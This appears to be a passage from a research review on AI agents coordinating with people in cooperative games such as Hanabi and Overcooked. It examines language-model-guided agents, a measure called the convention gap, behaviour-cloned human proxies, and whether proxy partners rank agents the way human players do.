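The agent's knowledge of people came from both the language model and a written catalogue of player styles that the researchers gave it. The catalogue included descriptions and examples, and was based on earlier experiments with people. A reinforcement-learning agent could also use such a catalogue, for example as a source of training partners.

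### Steering a learned agent with words

A language model can also run before the game, which avoids the delay. Hu and Sadigh (2023), in *Language Instructed Reinforcement Learning for Human-AI Coordination*, used one to influence which convention a reinforcement-learning agent settles on.

A game for two players, Alice and Bob, illustrates the problem. Only Alice can see which of five numbered balls are worth +1 and which are worth −1. She calls out a number from 1 to 5, and Bob either picks up a ball or ends the game. After Bob collects a ball, it goes back on the table with a value of −1.

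People would probably expect Bob to take the ball whose number Alice calls, and to stop when she repeats a number, since a repeated number can't refer to a good ball. But any code works equally well if both players share it. Alice could say "3" to mean ball 5, and ordinary reinforcement learning often produces codes that are just as arbitrary.

The researchers gave a small language model the instruction that Bob should select the same number as his partner, along with Alice's latest call. The model's probabilities for Bob's possible actions, $p_{\text{LM}}$, then entered his learning rule. He chose the action with the highest value of

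$$Q(\tau, a) + \lambda \log p_{\text{LM}}(a \mid \tau),$$

where $Q$ is the total future reward that he has learned to expect from action $a$ after history $\tau$, and $\lambda$ sets the influence of the language model. All ten training runs produced the natural code. The instruction doesn't mention stopping, so Bob learned that part from the reward.

In Hanabi, one agent was instructed to play the cards that its partner pointed out by colour, and a second agent to play those pointed out by rank. Given only the partner's last action, GPT-3.5 answered yes or no to whether the instruction called for each possible move. The agents learned everything else through reinforcement learning, starting from a level-1 off-belief learning agent.

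Ten people each played three games: one with a plain learned agent, one with an instructed agent whose instruction they had not seen, and one with the other instructed agent after reading its instruction. The order was random, and lost games scored zero.

| Partner | Average score | Games lost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain learned agent | 9.8 ± 3.4 | 5 of 10 |
| Instructed agent, instruction hidden | 7.8 ± 3.2 | 6 of 10 |
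| Instructed agent, instruction shown | 18.7 ± 2.2 | 1 of 10 |

These agents all averaged nearly 24 points with copies of themselves, and about the same with agents from other training runs of the same method. They lost about half their games with people who didn't know the agents' conventions. In all three conditions, teams averaged about 20 points in the games they didn't lose, so nearly all of the benefit came from losing fewer games.

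The instruction helped only when the person had read it. The difference between seeing and not seeing it was about 2.8 standard errors, a fairly clear result for ten people. When the instruction was hidden, the agent showed no sign of doing better than the plain agent. The language model turned the instruction into a convention that people could learn by reading the same sentence, not one they already expected.

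No participant received a written description of the plain agent's habits, so part of the benefit could come from being told how a partner plays. The plain agent marked playable cards with both colour and rank hints, which would be harder to sum up in a sentence. The language model may therefore have helped mainly by making the agent's play easy to describe.

### Language-planned opponents

*Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games* (Hösch, Sestini and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial in which people played against both an agent directed by a language model and a purely learned one. In the game, two teams of two fight to hold a zone for a total of eight seconds. About twice a second, the language model Gemma 3 27B picks one of four skills for each agent on its team: move to the zone, fight, defend the zone or retreat to recover health. Separate reinforcement-learning networks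 carry out the skills, choosing movements 12.5 times a second, so the agents never stop to wait for the model.

Fifteen people played against this language-planned team, against a team that learned the whole game with a single network, and against a team that followed hand-written rules. Human teams won most of their games. The language-planned team won 25.6% of its 90 games, the rule-based team 13.3% and the purely learned team 1.1%. Nine participants voted the language-planned agents the most human-like, five chose the purely learned ones and one chose the rule-based ones.

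Hösch and colleagues report that the votes differ significantly from an even split (p = .027), though a standard chi-square test on these counts gives .04. Either way, the result depends largely on the rule-based team receiving only one vote. The nine-to-five split between the language-planned and purely learned agents could easily arise by chance if people found them equally human-like.

The difference in wins is harder to dismiss, but it may not come from the language model's knowledge. The language-planned team had four specialised networks, while the purely learned team used one network for everything. The prompt also included tactical advice, such as having one agent guard the area while its teammate holds the zone. A fairer test would have a learned or hand-written planner choose among the same four networks.

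It is also unclear whether an agent that makes a good opponent would make a good partner. Some participants praised the language-planned team for being unpredictable, which makes an opponent more interesting. But in a cooperative cooking game, players who can't predict what their partner will do might both go for the same ingredient.

### The missing comparison

None of these trials had the same people cooperate with both a reinforcement-learning agent and a language model that makes decisions during play. Hu and Sadigh came close, but all of their agents were learned and no language model ran during the games. Co-π-tree, which its developers also tested with people, plays by rules that GPT-4o wrote beforehand. A trial that makes this comparison may exist elsewhere, but these trials can't show whether a language model that makes decisions during play is a better partner than a good learned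 agent.

Scores from different trials are not directly comparable. DPT-Agent scored 161 points in two-minute games with burgers and penalties, while the best agent in the GAMMA trial scored 93 in one-minute games with soup. The players, kitchens and controls also differed.

The models in these trials are also old. They include GPT-3.5, Llama 2, GPT-4o and Gemma 3, and none dates from 2026. Biswas and colleagues tested the much newer GPT-6.1, but only with artificial partners. Language models have become far more capable since the DPT-Agent tests, so a current one might well beat the state machine that every model lost to in early 2025. Hanabi would be an easy game for testing a current model with people, because players take turns and a delay of a few seconds does no harm.

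Some recent work uses language models in place of human partners. *CollabBench* (2026) gives these simulated partners profiles based on the Big Five, a standard set of personality traits. Partners with varied personalities made its cooking game harder, lowering the score by 23.1% compared with the usual uniform partners. But it is hard to tell from such tests whether a language model understands people, because the agent and its simulated partner may share the same mistaken ideas about how people behave.

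A new live trial would need to be larger than most of these. Scores in the DPT-Agent trial had a standard deviation of roughly 42 points across people. If modelling the partner truly adds 8.5 points, and a person's scores with two agents have a correlation of 0.5, researchers would need about 190 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit at the usual 5% level. That is nearly three times as many as took part in the DPT-Agent trial. The new trial should also include the state machine on its own.

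## What recorded human games show about human-like play

An agent can score well with people without playing like a person, so good scores don't prove that it has a human-like prior. Recorded games allow a more direct test because researchers can compare the agent's choices with people's. Hanabi suits this test especially well because its rules specify exactly what each hint reveals. Researchers can therefore calculate how well players would do if they took every hint literally.

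### The convention gap

Experienced Hanabi players often play cards that they can't fully identify, and those cards fail less often than the hints alone would suggest. Fukushima and colleagues call this difference the convention gap. Over $N$ plays, it is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{p}_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i,$$

where $\hat{p}_i$ is the probability that play $i$ fails, given only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view, and $y_i$ is 1 if the play failed and 0 if it succeeded.

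To find $\hat{p}$, one counts the unseen copies of every card the player might be holding. Suppose hints have narrowed a card to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The player can also see a red 2, a red 3, a red 4 and a blue 3 in the partner's hand and the discard pile. That leaves one unseen copy each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the blue 2 and 5, two copies of the blue 4, and no blue 3. Three of these eight cards are playable, so $\hat{p} = 5/8$. When hints also restrict the other cards in the hand, the calculation covers every possible combination of cards.

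If people succeed with such cards much more than three times in eight, they must be learning something extra from their partners' choices. Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content, and the player uses only what the game has shown.

| Players | Plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
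|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with people | 9,017 | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.2 |
| People with AI partners | 15,472 | 39.1% | 22.7% | +16.4 |
| Rule-based agents with each other | 62,479 | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 22,791 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.6 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 24,204 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.4 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 24,538 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.9 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24,731 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.9 |
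| Off-belief learning, level 5 | 24,871 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.7 |

The human pairs came from hanab.live, where players publish and teach their conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap. These pairs made good use of what they knew. If they had always played the card with the lowest literal risk, 15.6% of those plays would have failed, three times as many as actually failed.

The −0.6 for AI pairs comes from seven simple rule-based agents, and about 82% of their plays were certain to succeed. These plays add nothing to the gap, whatever the partner meant by a hint. Other AI agents clearly use conventions. Off-belief learning agents reached a gap of +21.7 points by level 5 without training on human games, so a large gap doesn't by itself show human-like play.

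### Why a larger gap can go with worse play

The gap depends on both how much risk a player takes and how the plays turn out. The human-AI games come from a 2017 study of three rule-based agents. One agent, Full, treated hints as instructions to play or discard. Its own plays had a gap of +16.9 points, but 15.4% of them failed. The other two, Intentional and Outer, almost never played an uncertain card, so their gaps were zero and almost none of their plays failed.

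A large gap doesn't require an agreement between the players either. In one simulation, an agent always played the newest card the latest hint pointed to, and its partner tended to hint at playable cards. The gap was +15.5 points, although 31% of the plays failed.

People's results also depended on their partner. They took similar risks with all three agents, with average predicted failure rates of 38% to 41%, but only 14.4% of their plays failed with Full and 17.6% with Intentional, which chose hints to prompt particular actions. The failure rate was 34.4% with Outer, which gave new information. The difference persisted when the researchers compared the same people's games with different agents. An agent can therefore help people by choosing hints that suggest a sensible action, even if it never learned a human convention.

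Two of the 228 participants made 53% of the human plays in these games, while the median participant played only two games. This imbalance does not seem to have distorted the overall gap much. The gap is +14.6 points if every participant counts equally and +16.8 points without those two people.

### Language models in Hanabi

Language models have become reasonably good at Hanabi. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) compared their scores with those from 80,699 recorded human games. The best models, playing with copies of themselves, scored at about the lower quartile of the human games. However, two teams can reach the same score in very different ways.

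Fukushima and colleagues looked at the plays themselves in an appendix to their study. They paired each of five language-model setups with a new version of Full for 50 games. In this table, a "certain" play is one that couldn't fail, given the hints and the visible cards.

| Model | Plays | Certain plays | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 158 | 96% | 2.0% | 0.6% | +1.3 |
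| GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning | 171 | 97% | 1.5% | 1.8% | −0.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, without reasoning | 190 | 71% | 21.2% | 22.6% | −1.4 |
| Qwen3.6-A3B, with reasoning | 112 | 86% | 5.4% | 3.6% | +1.9 |
| Qwen3.6-A3B, without reasoning | 95 | 82% | 10.0% | 4.2% | +5.8 |

GPT-5.4 played only about three cards a game and discarded about fifteen. Nearly all of its plays were certain, so its small gap is weak evidence of how it understood hints. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning provides slightly better evidence because it played 56 uncertain cards. About 77% of them failed, compared with a predicted 72%, so it showed no sign of benefiting from any extra meaning in Full's hints.

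The models' own hints were more useful. Full's plays had a gap of +11.8 to +37.8 points with these partners, so the models' choice of hints gave Full information beyond the hints' literal content. The models may simply have tended to point out playable cards.

The models were far more cautious than the people in the earlier games, who made safe plays only 35% of the time with AI partners. But the prompt listed the possible identities of each card, which made safe plays easy to spot, and a different prompt might produce bolder play. Most games also stopped after 30 rounds with cards left in the deck. Each model kept notes from one game to the next, so its 50 games were effectively a single run in which it could settle into a habit.

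### What a clone keeps and loses

The overall gap can't show whether two players use the same conventions, so *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) sorts the plays by situation and compares people with the off-belief learning agents.

Both groups often played a card immediately after a colour hint pointed to it. Such plays made up 29% of people's plays and 40% of the level-5 agent's, with a gap of about 40 points for each. The agent had evidently learned on its own that a colour hint usually means "play this card".

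People also hinted at one card to tell their partner to play a different one, which the agents hardly ever did. One such convention, which players on hanab.live call a finesse, tells the partner to play a card from an agreed position in their hand. In 193 cases, people played a card that no hint had pointed to, right after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the hints' literal meaning alone, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

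The same pattern appeared in 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. The gap sizes across situations correlated at 0.97 with those in the first set of human games, though both sets come from the same website.

Fukushima and Puphal then used behaviour cloning, without reinforcement learning, to train a model on 1,700 of those released games. For comparison, they trained a second clone the same way on games played by the level-5 agent. Neither clone could play sensibly with copies of itself, and the one trained on human games scored zero in every game. The researchers therefore paired each clone with the level-5 agent for 500 games and measured only the clone's plays.

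| Situation | Gap for people | Gap for the human clone |
|---|---|---|
| Newest card, right after a colour hint pointing to it | About +51 | +59.9 |
| Any card, after a colour hint about a different card | +61.3 | −5.7 |
| Any card, after a rank hint about a different card | +41.1 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | +48.8 | −32.0 |
| Older card, never hinted | +43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone of human players kept the common colour-hint convention but did badly where people had relied on rarer ones. The clone of the level-5 agent kept most of that agent's pattern with the same amount of data, so the training method can reproduce conventions. The human clone was probably trained on too few examples of the rarer ones. For example, only about 1% of plays in the released games were of the newest card without a hint.

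The choice of test partner weakens this conclusion. A finesse only works if the partner intends it, and the level-5 agent had never learned human finesses, so even a person who knew the convention might do badly with that agent. In the 2017 games, 84% of the unhinted cards that people played with AI partners failed, compared with a predicted 72%. The clone of the level-5 agent did much better than the human clone on the newest unhinted card, but it had learned from games played by its test partner. A fairer test would put the human clone in recorded positions where a person had just signalled a finesse and check whether it chose the right card.

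Fukushima and Puphal did not measure the proxies that Dizdarević and colleagues use in their challenge. Those proxies may have kept more of the rare conventions, because they learned from a far larger archive and had a second stage of training. More data helped the level-5 clones, whose correlation with the original agent's pattern rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000.

Still, the published checks on the challenge proxies could easily miss such a loss, because only 2% to 4% of people's plays in the two sets of recorded games follow a hint about another card.

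### Stag hunts and other games with separate scores

In a stag hunt, two players can catch a valuable stag if they cooperate, or each can settle for a less valuable hare. The players have separate scores, so this isn't a common-payoff game, but each still has to guess what the other will do. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (Justus and Baber, 2025) uses a version in which each player scores 5 if both go for the stag. A player who goes for it alone gets nothing, and a hare is always worth 1.

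In an earlier study, 30 people with little knowledge of game theory and two expert judges had chosen between stag and hare in 15 layouts of a small grid. Justus and Baber gave language models the same layouts, described as four distances: from each hunter to the stag and to the nearest hare. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.60 and Mixtral 8x22B scored 0.58, but the 30 participants scored only 0.07. In simple percentages, Llama agreed with the experts on 80% of choices and the participants on 53%.

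These two models therefore chose more like experts than the participants did. This may be useful in a teammate but is a poor result for a program meant to stand in for ordinary people. The researchers could make the models more cautious or daring by adding a sentence such as "You are risk averse" to the prompt. But to imitate a particular group that way, they would first need to know how much risk those people take.

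In another experiment, 10 people moved a hunter around the grid while a script controlled their partner. The language models then played the same game. The researchers compared the paths by eye and found that many of the models' paths were similar to a person's. This is weak evidence of human-like thinking, because a five-by-five grid has few sensible routes to a target.

Models can also be much more cooperative than people. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) tested five small open models in a repeated game where each player can gain by betraying the other. When players kept changing opponents, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80% of the time.

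Language models also differ in how often they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, found that cooperation rates among 25 models ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. This range suggests that models do not all learn the same view of how people cooperate from human text. But the models behaved very similarly in coordination games, which are closer to Overcooked and Hanabi. The differences may matter less in those two games, because players share a score and have no reason to betray a partner.

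### Guessing what a stranger will choose

Two strangers can sometimes coordinate by choosing whatever stands out, such as the odd lever in Hu and colleagues' game. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this with 301 people and 16 language models. They asked for a city, a colour, a letter and nine other things. Some participants could give any valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and some had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer.

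| Task | Two people | Two copies of a model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Language models were much better than people at matching, mainly because they gave similar answers even when they weren't trying to match. That helps two copies of a model match each other, but it doesn't show that either could predict a person's answer, and the experiment never paired a model with a person. When the researchers told the models that their partner was a person, the copies agreed about as often as before, though they could have both switched to the same new answers.

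The models' difficulty in choosing a different action from their partner matters more in a cooking game, where one cook should often fetch a dish while the other gets an onion. Mu and colleagues saw a similar problem when two copies of the same language-model agent kept getting in each other's way.

*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, by Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), examines what stands out to models and to people. The researchers gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions from an earlier study, in which about 50 people in Amsterdam had answered one set and about 50 in Nottingham the other. When the aim was to match a partner, models agreed with one another about as well as people did on the Amsterdam questions, but clearly less well on the Nottingham questions. On the Nottingham set, the one model the researchers analysed in detail favoured options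 in the middle of a range, while people used a wider mix of cues.

Asking the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to people raised their agreement to the human level or above on both sets, so the models evidently had more information about human culture than they used by default. Asking for the option most salient to people had little effect, and longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Aharon and colleagues report that simple prompts can also improve coordination between models and people.

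### Forming a convention during play

People can also develop new conventions with a partner. Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) studied this in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*. Each participant was paired with either a person or GPT-5, and the two took turns describing ambiguous figures made of simple shapes for the other to pick out from a grid. Each of ten figures came up five times.

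People could form conventions with each other, and so could two copies of GPT-5, but people and GPT-5 struggled to form them together. Pairs of people improved from 81% to 93% accuracy and cut their descriptions from about 20 words to 6. They mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater". Two copies of GPT-5 improved from 56% to 99%, but they still used about 56 words per description at the end and mostly described the figures' geometry. Mixed pairs improved only from 54% to about 70%.

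In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions then looked much more like a person's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human. Accuracy improved slightly but remained well below that of human pairs. GPT-5 could imitate the style of human descriptions but did not fully interpret the figures as people did.

### How far a human-like prior has been shown to exist

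Language models have a human-like prior in the limited sense that they have information about people that an agent trained only in self-play lacks. The experiments on cultural cues and descriptions show that a short prompt can bring out some of this information.

There is much less evidence that language models use it without being told to. GPT-5.4's extreme caution in Hanabi, GPT-5's geometric descriptions, and DeepSeek-R1's much better two-player Hanabi score after it was told the conventions all suggest that the models' default behaviour differs from people's. Newer models or better prompts may remove some of these differences. None of these comparisons comes from Overcooked, where language-model agents have their largest leads over reinforcement-learning agents.

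A stronger test would be to have a language model predict people's moves in recorded games. For two-player Hanabi, the baseline could be the 33% accuracy of Dizdarević and colleagues' agent when nothing kept it close to human play. A language model that did much better without training on games from that website would have a measurable prior about how people play. The test games would have to come from the private part of the archive, because the model might have been trained on the public ones.

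Even a high score on that test wouldn't show that the model was a good partner. The clone trained on the challenge's released games had learned only to predict people, and it did worse with the proxies than any other agent.

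## Whether proxies rank agents as people do

A human proxy can imitate people poorly and still be useful, as long as the agents that do well with it also do well with people. Checking this requires pairing the same trained agents with both proxies and people, which only a few teams have done. In their studies, the agent that did best with proxies usually also did best with people. There is much less evidence about whether the other agents rank in the same order with both, and almost none about agents that use language models.

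### Comparing two rankings

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. Suppose researchers rank $n$ agents by their scores with people, and again by their scores with a proxy. If $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties, the correlation is

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Identical rankings give 1, opposite rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. The formula squares the differences in rank, so one agent ranked two places off counts as much as four agents each ranked one place off.

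Wang and colleagues used this measure to check ZSC-Eval, their toolkit for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. They recruited 152 people through a university and kept the data from 145. Each person played a one-minute game with each of seven agents in Coordination Ring and again in Counter Circuit. The published comparison ranks five of those agents: self-play, Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), maximum entropy population-based training (MEP), cooperative open-ended learning (COLE) and Hidden-utility Self-Play (HSP). HSP trains partly with partners that have their own preferences, such as a dislike of fetching onions.

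In Counter Circuit, people and the behaviour-cloned proxy ranked the agents as follows.

| Agent | Rank with people | Rank with the clone | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSP | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| MEP | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| FCP | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| COLE | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-play | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 8, so

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6 \times 8}{5 \times 24} = 0.6.$$

In Coordination Ring, people ranked MEP first, FCP second and HSP third. The clone's ranking differed only in swapping FCP and HSP, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the rank correlation is 0.9.

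### How little five agents can establish

Five agents can be ordered in only 120 ways, so even a high correlation can arise by chance. If the clone's order were random, it would have a 4% chance of correlating with the human order at 0.9 or higher, since 5 of the 120 orders do (the identical order and the four that swap two neighbours). For 0.6 or higher, the count is 21 of 120, or 17.5%. The Counter Circuit result could therefore easily be luck, and the Coordination Ring result only just passes the usual 5% threshold.

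The two kitchens together provide somewhat stronger evidence than either does alone. If their results were independent, random rankings would match people's rankings this closely overall in 242 of 14,400 cases, or 1.7%. The results aren't really independent, because a training method that produces a bad partner in one kitchen will often produce a bad partner in the other.

Beating chance is also an easy standard to meet. Self-play came last in both kitchens, with people and with the clone, as most researchers would have guessed without a test. Among the other four agents, the correlation is still 0.8 in Coordination Ring but only 0.2 in Counter Circuit. A team that relied on the clone in Counter Circuit would have chosen MEP, which people ranked third, over HSP, which they ranked first.

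When a proxy picks the wrong agent, the number of points people lose by playing with that agent instead of the best one is a more useful measure than ranks. Two agents that swap places may be half a soup or four soups apart, and a swap between nearly equal agents hardly matters.

Human rankings also vary from study to study. In Counter Circuit, Wang and colleagues' participants did better with FCP than with MEP, while people in the GAMMA trial did far better with MEP. Each team trained its own versions, with different numbers of practice partners, so agents with the same name differed between the studies. A proxy ranking from one paper therefore can't be checked against a human ranking from another.

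### Partners with preferences of their own

ZSC-Eval's own test partners are neither clones nor ordinary self-play agents. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that people who want different things will play differently, and they give each partner a reward of its own. Partner $i$ receives

$$r_i = r + \sum_j w_{ij}\,\phi_j,$$

where $r$ is the game's reward, $\phi_j$ is 1 when event $j$ happens and 0 otherwise, and $w_{ij}$ is how much the partner likes or dislikes that event. Picking up an onion, for example, may be worth −20, 0 or 10. A partner that loses 20 points whenever it delivers a soup will leave the serving to someone else. No partner has strong feelings about more than three events, and each still gets something for the team's score, which discourages sabotage.

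A second agent trains alongside each partner and receives only the ordinary reward. It approximates the partner's best response, the policy that scores highest with that partner. The researchers generated up to 194 partners for a kitchen and discarded those that couldn't deliver a soup even with their best response.

Many of the remaining partners call for the same help. A cook who avoids onions and a cook who loves serving behave differently, but both may need a teammate who keeps the pots full. Wang and colleagues therefore choose partners whose best responses differ, instead of partners who merely look different themselves. They count how often each best response does things such as picking up an onion or a dish, write the counts as a vector $\theta_i$, and look for a set of partners that gives a large value of

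$$\det(K), \qquad K_{ij} = \theta_i \cdot \theta_j.$$

If one best response fetches three onions and one dish, and another fetches one onion and three dishes, the matrix has 10 on its diagonal and 6 elsewhere, so its determinant is 100 − 36 = 64. If both fetched three onions and one dish, every entry would be 10 and the determinant would be zero, so the second partner would add nothing. The final set also includes half-trained versions of the chosen partners, to represent less skilled players.

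The last step changes the score. Some partners are so limited that nobody could earn much with them, while others make almost any agent look good. ZSC-Eval divides the agent's score by what the best response achieves with the same partner:

$$\text{proximity}(\pi, h) = \frac{J(\pi, h)}{J(\mathrm{BR}(h), h)}.$$

An agent that scores 60 with a partner whose best response scores 80 gets a ratio of 0.75. If it scores 120 with a partner where 240 was possible, its ratio is 0.5, despite the higher score. The evaluation then averages the middle half of these ratios, so a few extreme partners can't determine the result.

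The table compares three kinds of test partner by how closely their rankings matched the human one.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval's partners | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Behaviour-cloned proxy | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Trained self-play agents | 0.7 | 0.1 |

ZSC-Eval's partners ranked the agents in Counter Circuit exactly as people did, although the partners were not trained on human play. In Coordination Ring they produced the same order as the clone, so their only advantage over the clone is how they ranked HSP and MEP in Counter Circuit.

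This pair of agents is an awkward basis for the advantage because HSP's practice partners were made in almost the same way as ZSC-Eval's test partners, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. HSP may therefore have done well in the test because it had trained with similar partners. People also ranked HSP first, but the test may have matched their ranking only because of this similarity. A better check would use only agents that had never trained with partners of this kind.

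The poor result for self-play partners is more worrying for comparisons between language-model and reinforcement-learning agents. In Counter Circuit, self-play partners ranked COLE first and HSP fourth, almost the reverse of the ranking from people. The correlation between the two rankings falls from 0.1 to −0.8 when the self-play agent, which is last in both, is excluded. Most of the tests in which ProAgent and Co-π-tree beat reinforcement-learning agents used reinforcement-learning agents as partners, and one of their largest leads was in this kitchen. Those partners were more varied than plain self-play agents, and the leads were much larger than the difference needed to swap two agents ranked next to each other. Still, there is no good evidence that such partners rank agents as people would.

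The choice of kitchen also affects how meaningful a ranking is. In tests with ZSC-Eval's partners, the learned agents all did about equally well in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, so a ranking of them there would be mostly noise, whoever their partners were.

### Predictions that helped only with people

Co-π-tree gives a clearer example of artificial partners and people ranking agents differently. Zhang and colleagues tested the full version, which acts on its guess about its partner, and two variants. For one variant, GPT-4o still wrote rules for guessing as a step in its reasoning, but the agent ignores the guess when it acts. The other has no rules for guessing. All three share the same executor, so path planning can't explain the differences between them.

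The table shows their average scores with artificial partners. Each figure is the average of the two player positions.

| Kitchen | Full version | Ignores its guess | Makes no guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 181 | 176 | 167 |
| Coordination Ring | 164 | 169 | 155 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 112 | 106 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 262 | 251 |
| Forced Coordination | 49 | 55 | 47 |

The version that ignores its guess led in six of the ten combinations of kitchen and position. Overall, it averaged 155.0 points and the full version 153.6, nearly a tie. Based on the scores with these partners, a developer could reasonably have left the guess out of the agent's decisions.

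With people, the full version had the highest average score in all five kitchens. The version that ignores its guess came next, ahead of the one that makes no guess. The participants were 20 volunteers from a local university, nearly all new to Overcooked. After at least five practice rounds, each volunteer played two games with every agent, one in each position.

Zhang and colleagues used Mann–Whitney U tests, which compare two groups of scores by rank, and corrected for multiple comparisons. They report that the results favoured the full version in most comparisons. Those tests are hard to assess because the researchers assigned the volunteers to kitchens but don't say how many played in each. An even split would mean four per kitchen. With four scores for each agent, the smallest p-value this test can give is 2/70, or .029, and correcting for two comparisons raises it to .057. A significant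 result would therefore need more than four people in a kitchen.

The full version came first in all five kitchens, which is better evidence. If the three versions were equally good and different people played in each kitchen, the chance of this would be 1 in 243.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that guesses are less useful when a partner's behaviour is hard to interpret. This seems plausible, because a person holding an onion is usually about to put it in a pot, as GPT-4o's rules assume, but a learned agent in an unfamiliar situation may just stand in a corner with it. A teammate that relies on the rule will then wrongly plan on the onion reaching the pot.

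This is also some of the best evidence that a language model's expectations about its partner help with people in particular. Acting on its guess about the partner made almost no difference on average with artificial partners but seems to have helped with people, as one would expect if the model's prior were human-like. The expectations were very simple, though. The trial also doesn't show whether scores with the clone alone would have ranked the agents as scores with people did, because the artificial scores are averages over five learned agents and one clone.

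### Three methods that won both tests

Three studies report how reinforcement-learning agents performed with both clones and people. They tested Fictitious Co-Play, Cross-Environment Co-Play and, more recently, a method called state blocking.

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create varied practice partners by making each one avoid something. They pick a situation $b$ from earlier games, such as standing on a particular square, and penalise the partner for getting close to it. If the partner's next move leads to situation $s'$, its reward becomes

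$$\tilde{r} = r - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s' - b \rVert + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The partner still has to make soup, so it finds another way to do it. If the blocked situation lies on its usual route round the kitchen, for instance, it may learn to go the other way.

A partner blocked from doing something essential, such as picking up a plate, would be useless. The researchers therefore estimate how much value the partner loses when they block each situation, and as training goes on they less often block those that cause the largest losses. The main agent practises with these partners half the time and with copies of itself the other half. It receives the ordinary reward and isn't told what its partner is avoiding.

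In Counter Circuit, agents from separate runs of this method averaged 168 points together, compared with 107 for the next best method, Fictitious Co-Play. Without the blocked partners, this method's score fell to 38.

Kang and colleagues then tested seven methods with clones and with 40 people. Each person played 35 one-minute games, one with each method in each of the five standard kitchens. The table compares the results of the three studies.

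| Method | Participants | Order with clones | Order with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 114 | First of four; the clone-trained agent beat self-play | First of four; the clone-trained agent beat self-play and roughly tied with the population-trained agent |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play | 73 | First on average over five kitchens | First in both kitchens tested |
| State blocking | 40 | First in all five kitchens | First in all five kitchens |

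Every time, the agent that scored highest with the clones also scored highest with people, by a statistically significant margin. The order of the other agents is less certain. Zhang and colleagues and Kang and colleagues show those scores only in charts, as do Strouse and colleagues for the population-trained agent's score with the clone, so readers can't calculate an exact Spearman correlation.

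The agreement is also weaker evidence for clones than it seems, because other partners would have picked out the same winners. Strouse and colleagues tested their agents with a varied group of self-play agents and with untrained agents that acted almost at random. Fictitious Co-Play came first with both, as it did with 114 people, even though untrained agents are nothing like people. Cross-Environment Co-Play and state blocking also led when agents played with partners from separate runs of their own method. Almost any reasonable test will identify the best agent when it is much better than the rest. Proxies matter more when the agents are close, as HSP, MEP and FCP may have been in Wang and colleagues' trial.

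In all three studies, the researchers' own new method won. A team whose method wins with clones but loses with people has less reason to publish, or may change the method first, so published studies probably make proxies look more reliable than they are.

### How proxies decide what people get to test

Researchers often choose agents for live trials because the agents did well with artificial partners, as in Strouse and colleagues' study. This saves money, but the trials can't show when a proxy has wrongly ranked an agent too low to be included.

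Suppose a research team has six agents. A clone ranks them A, B, C, D, E, F, and people would rank them D, A, B, C, E, F, so the rank correlation is 0.66. The team can test only three agents with people, so it picks the clone's top two and keeps F as a weak baseline. People rank those three A, B, F, as the clone did. The team reports perfect agreement because it didn't test D, which people would have ranked first.

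The choice of agents can also make a proxy look worse than it is. If the team had tested only A, B and C, and those three were nearly equal, their order with people could easily have differed by chance from their order with the clone, even if scores with the clone were good at separating strong agents from weak ones. The correlation in a live trial therefore depends on which agents the researchers included, and including a very weak baseline usually raises it.

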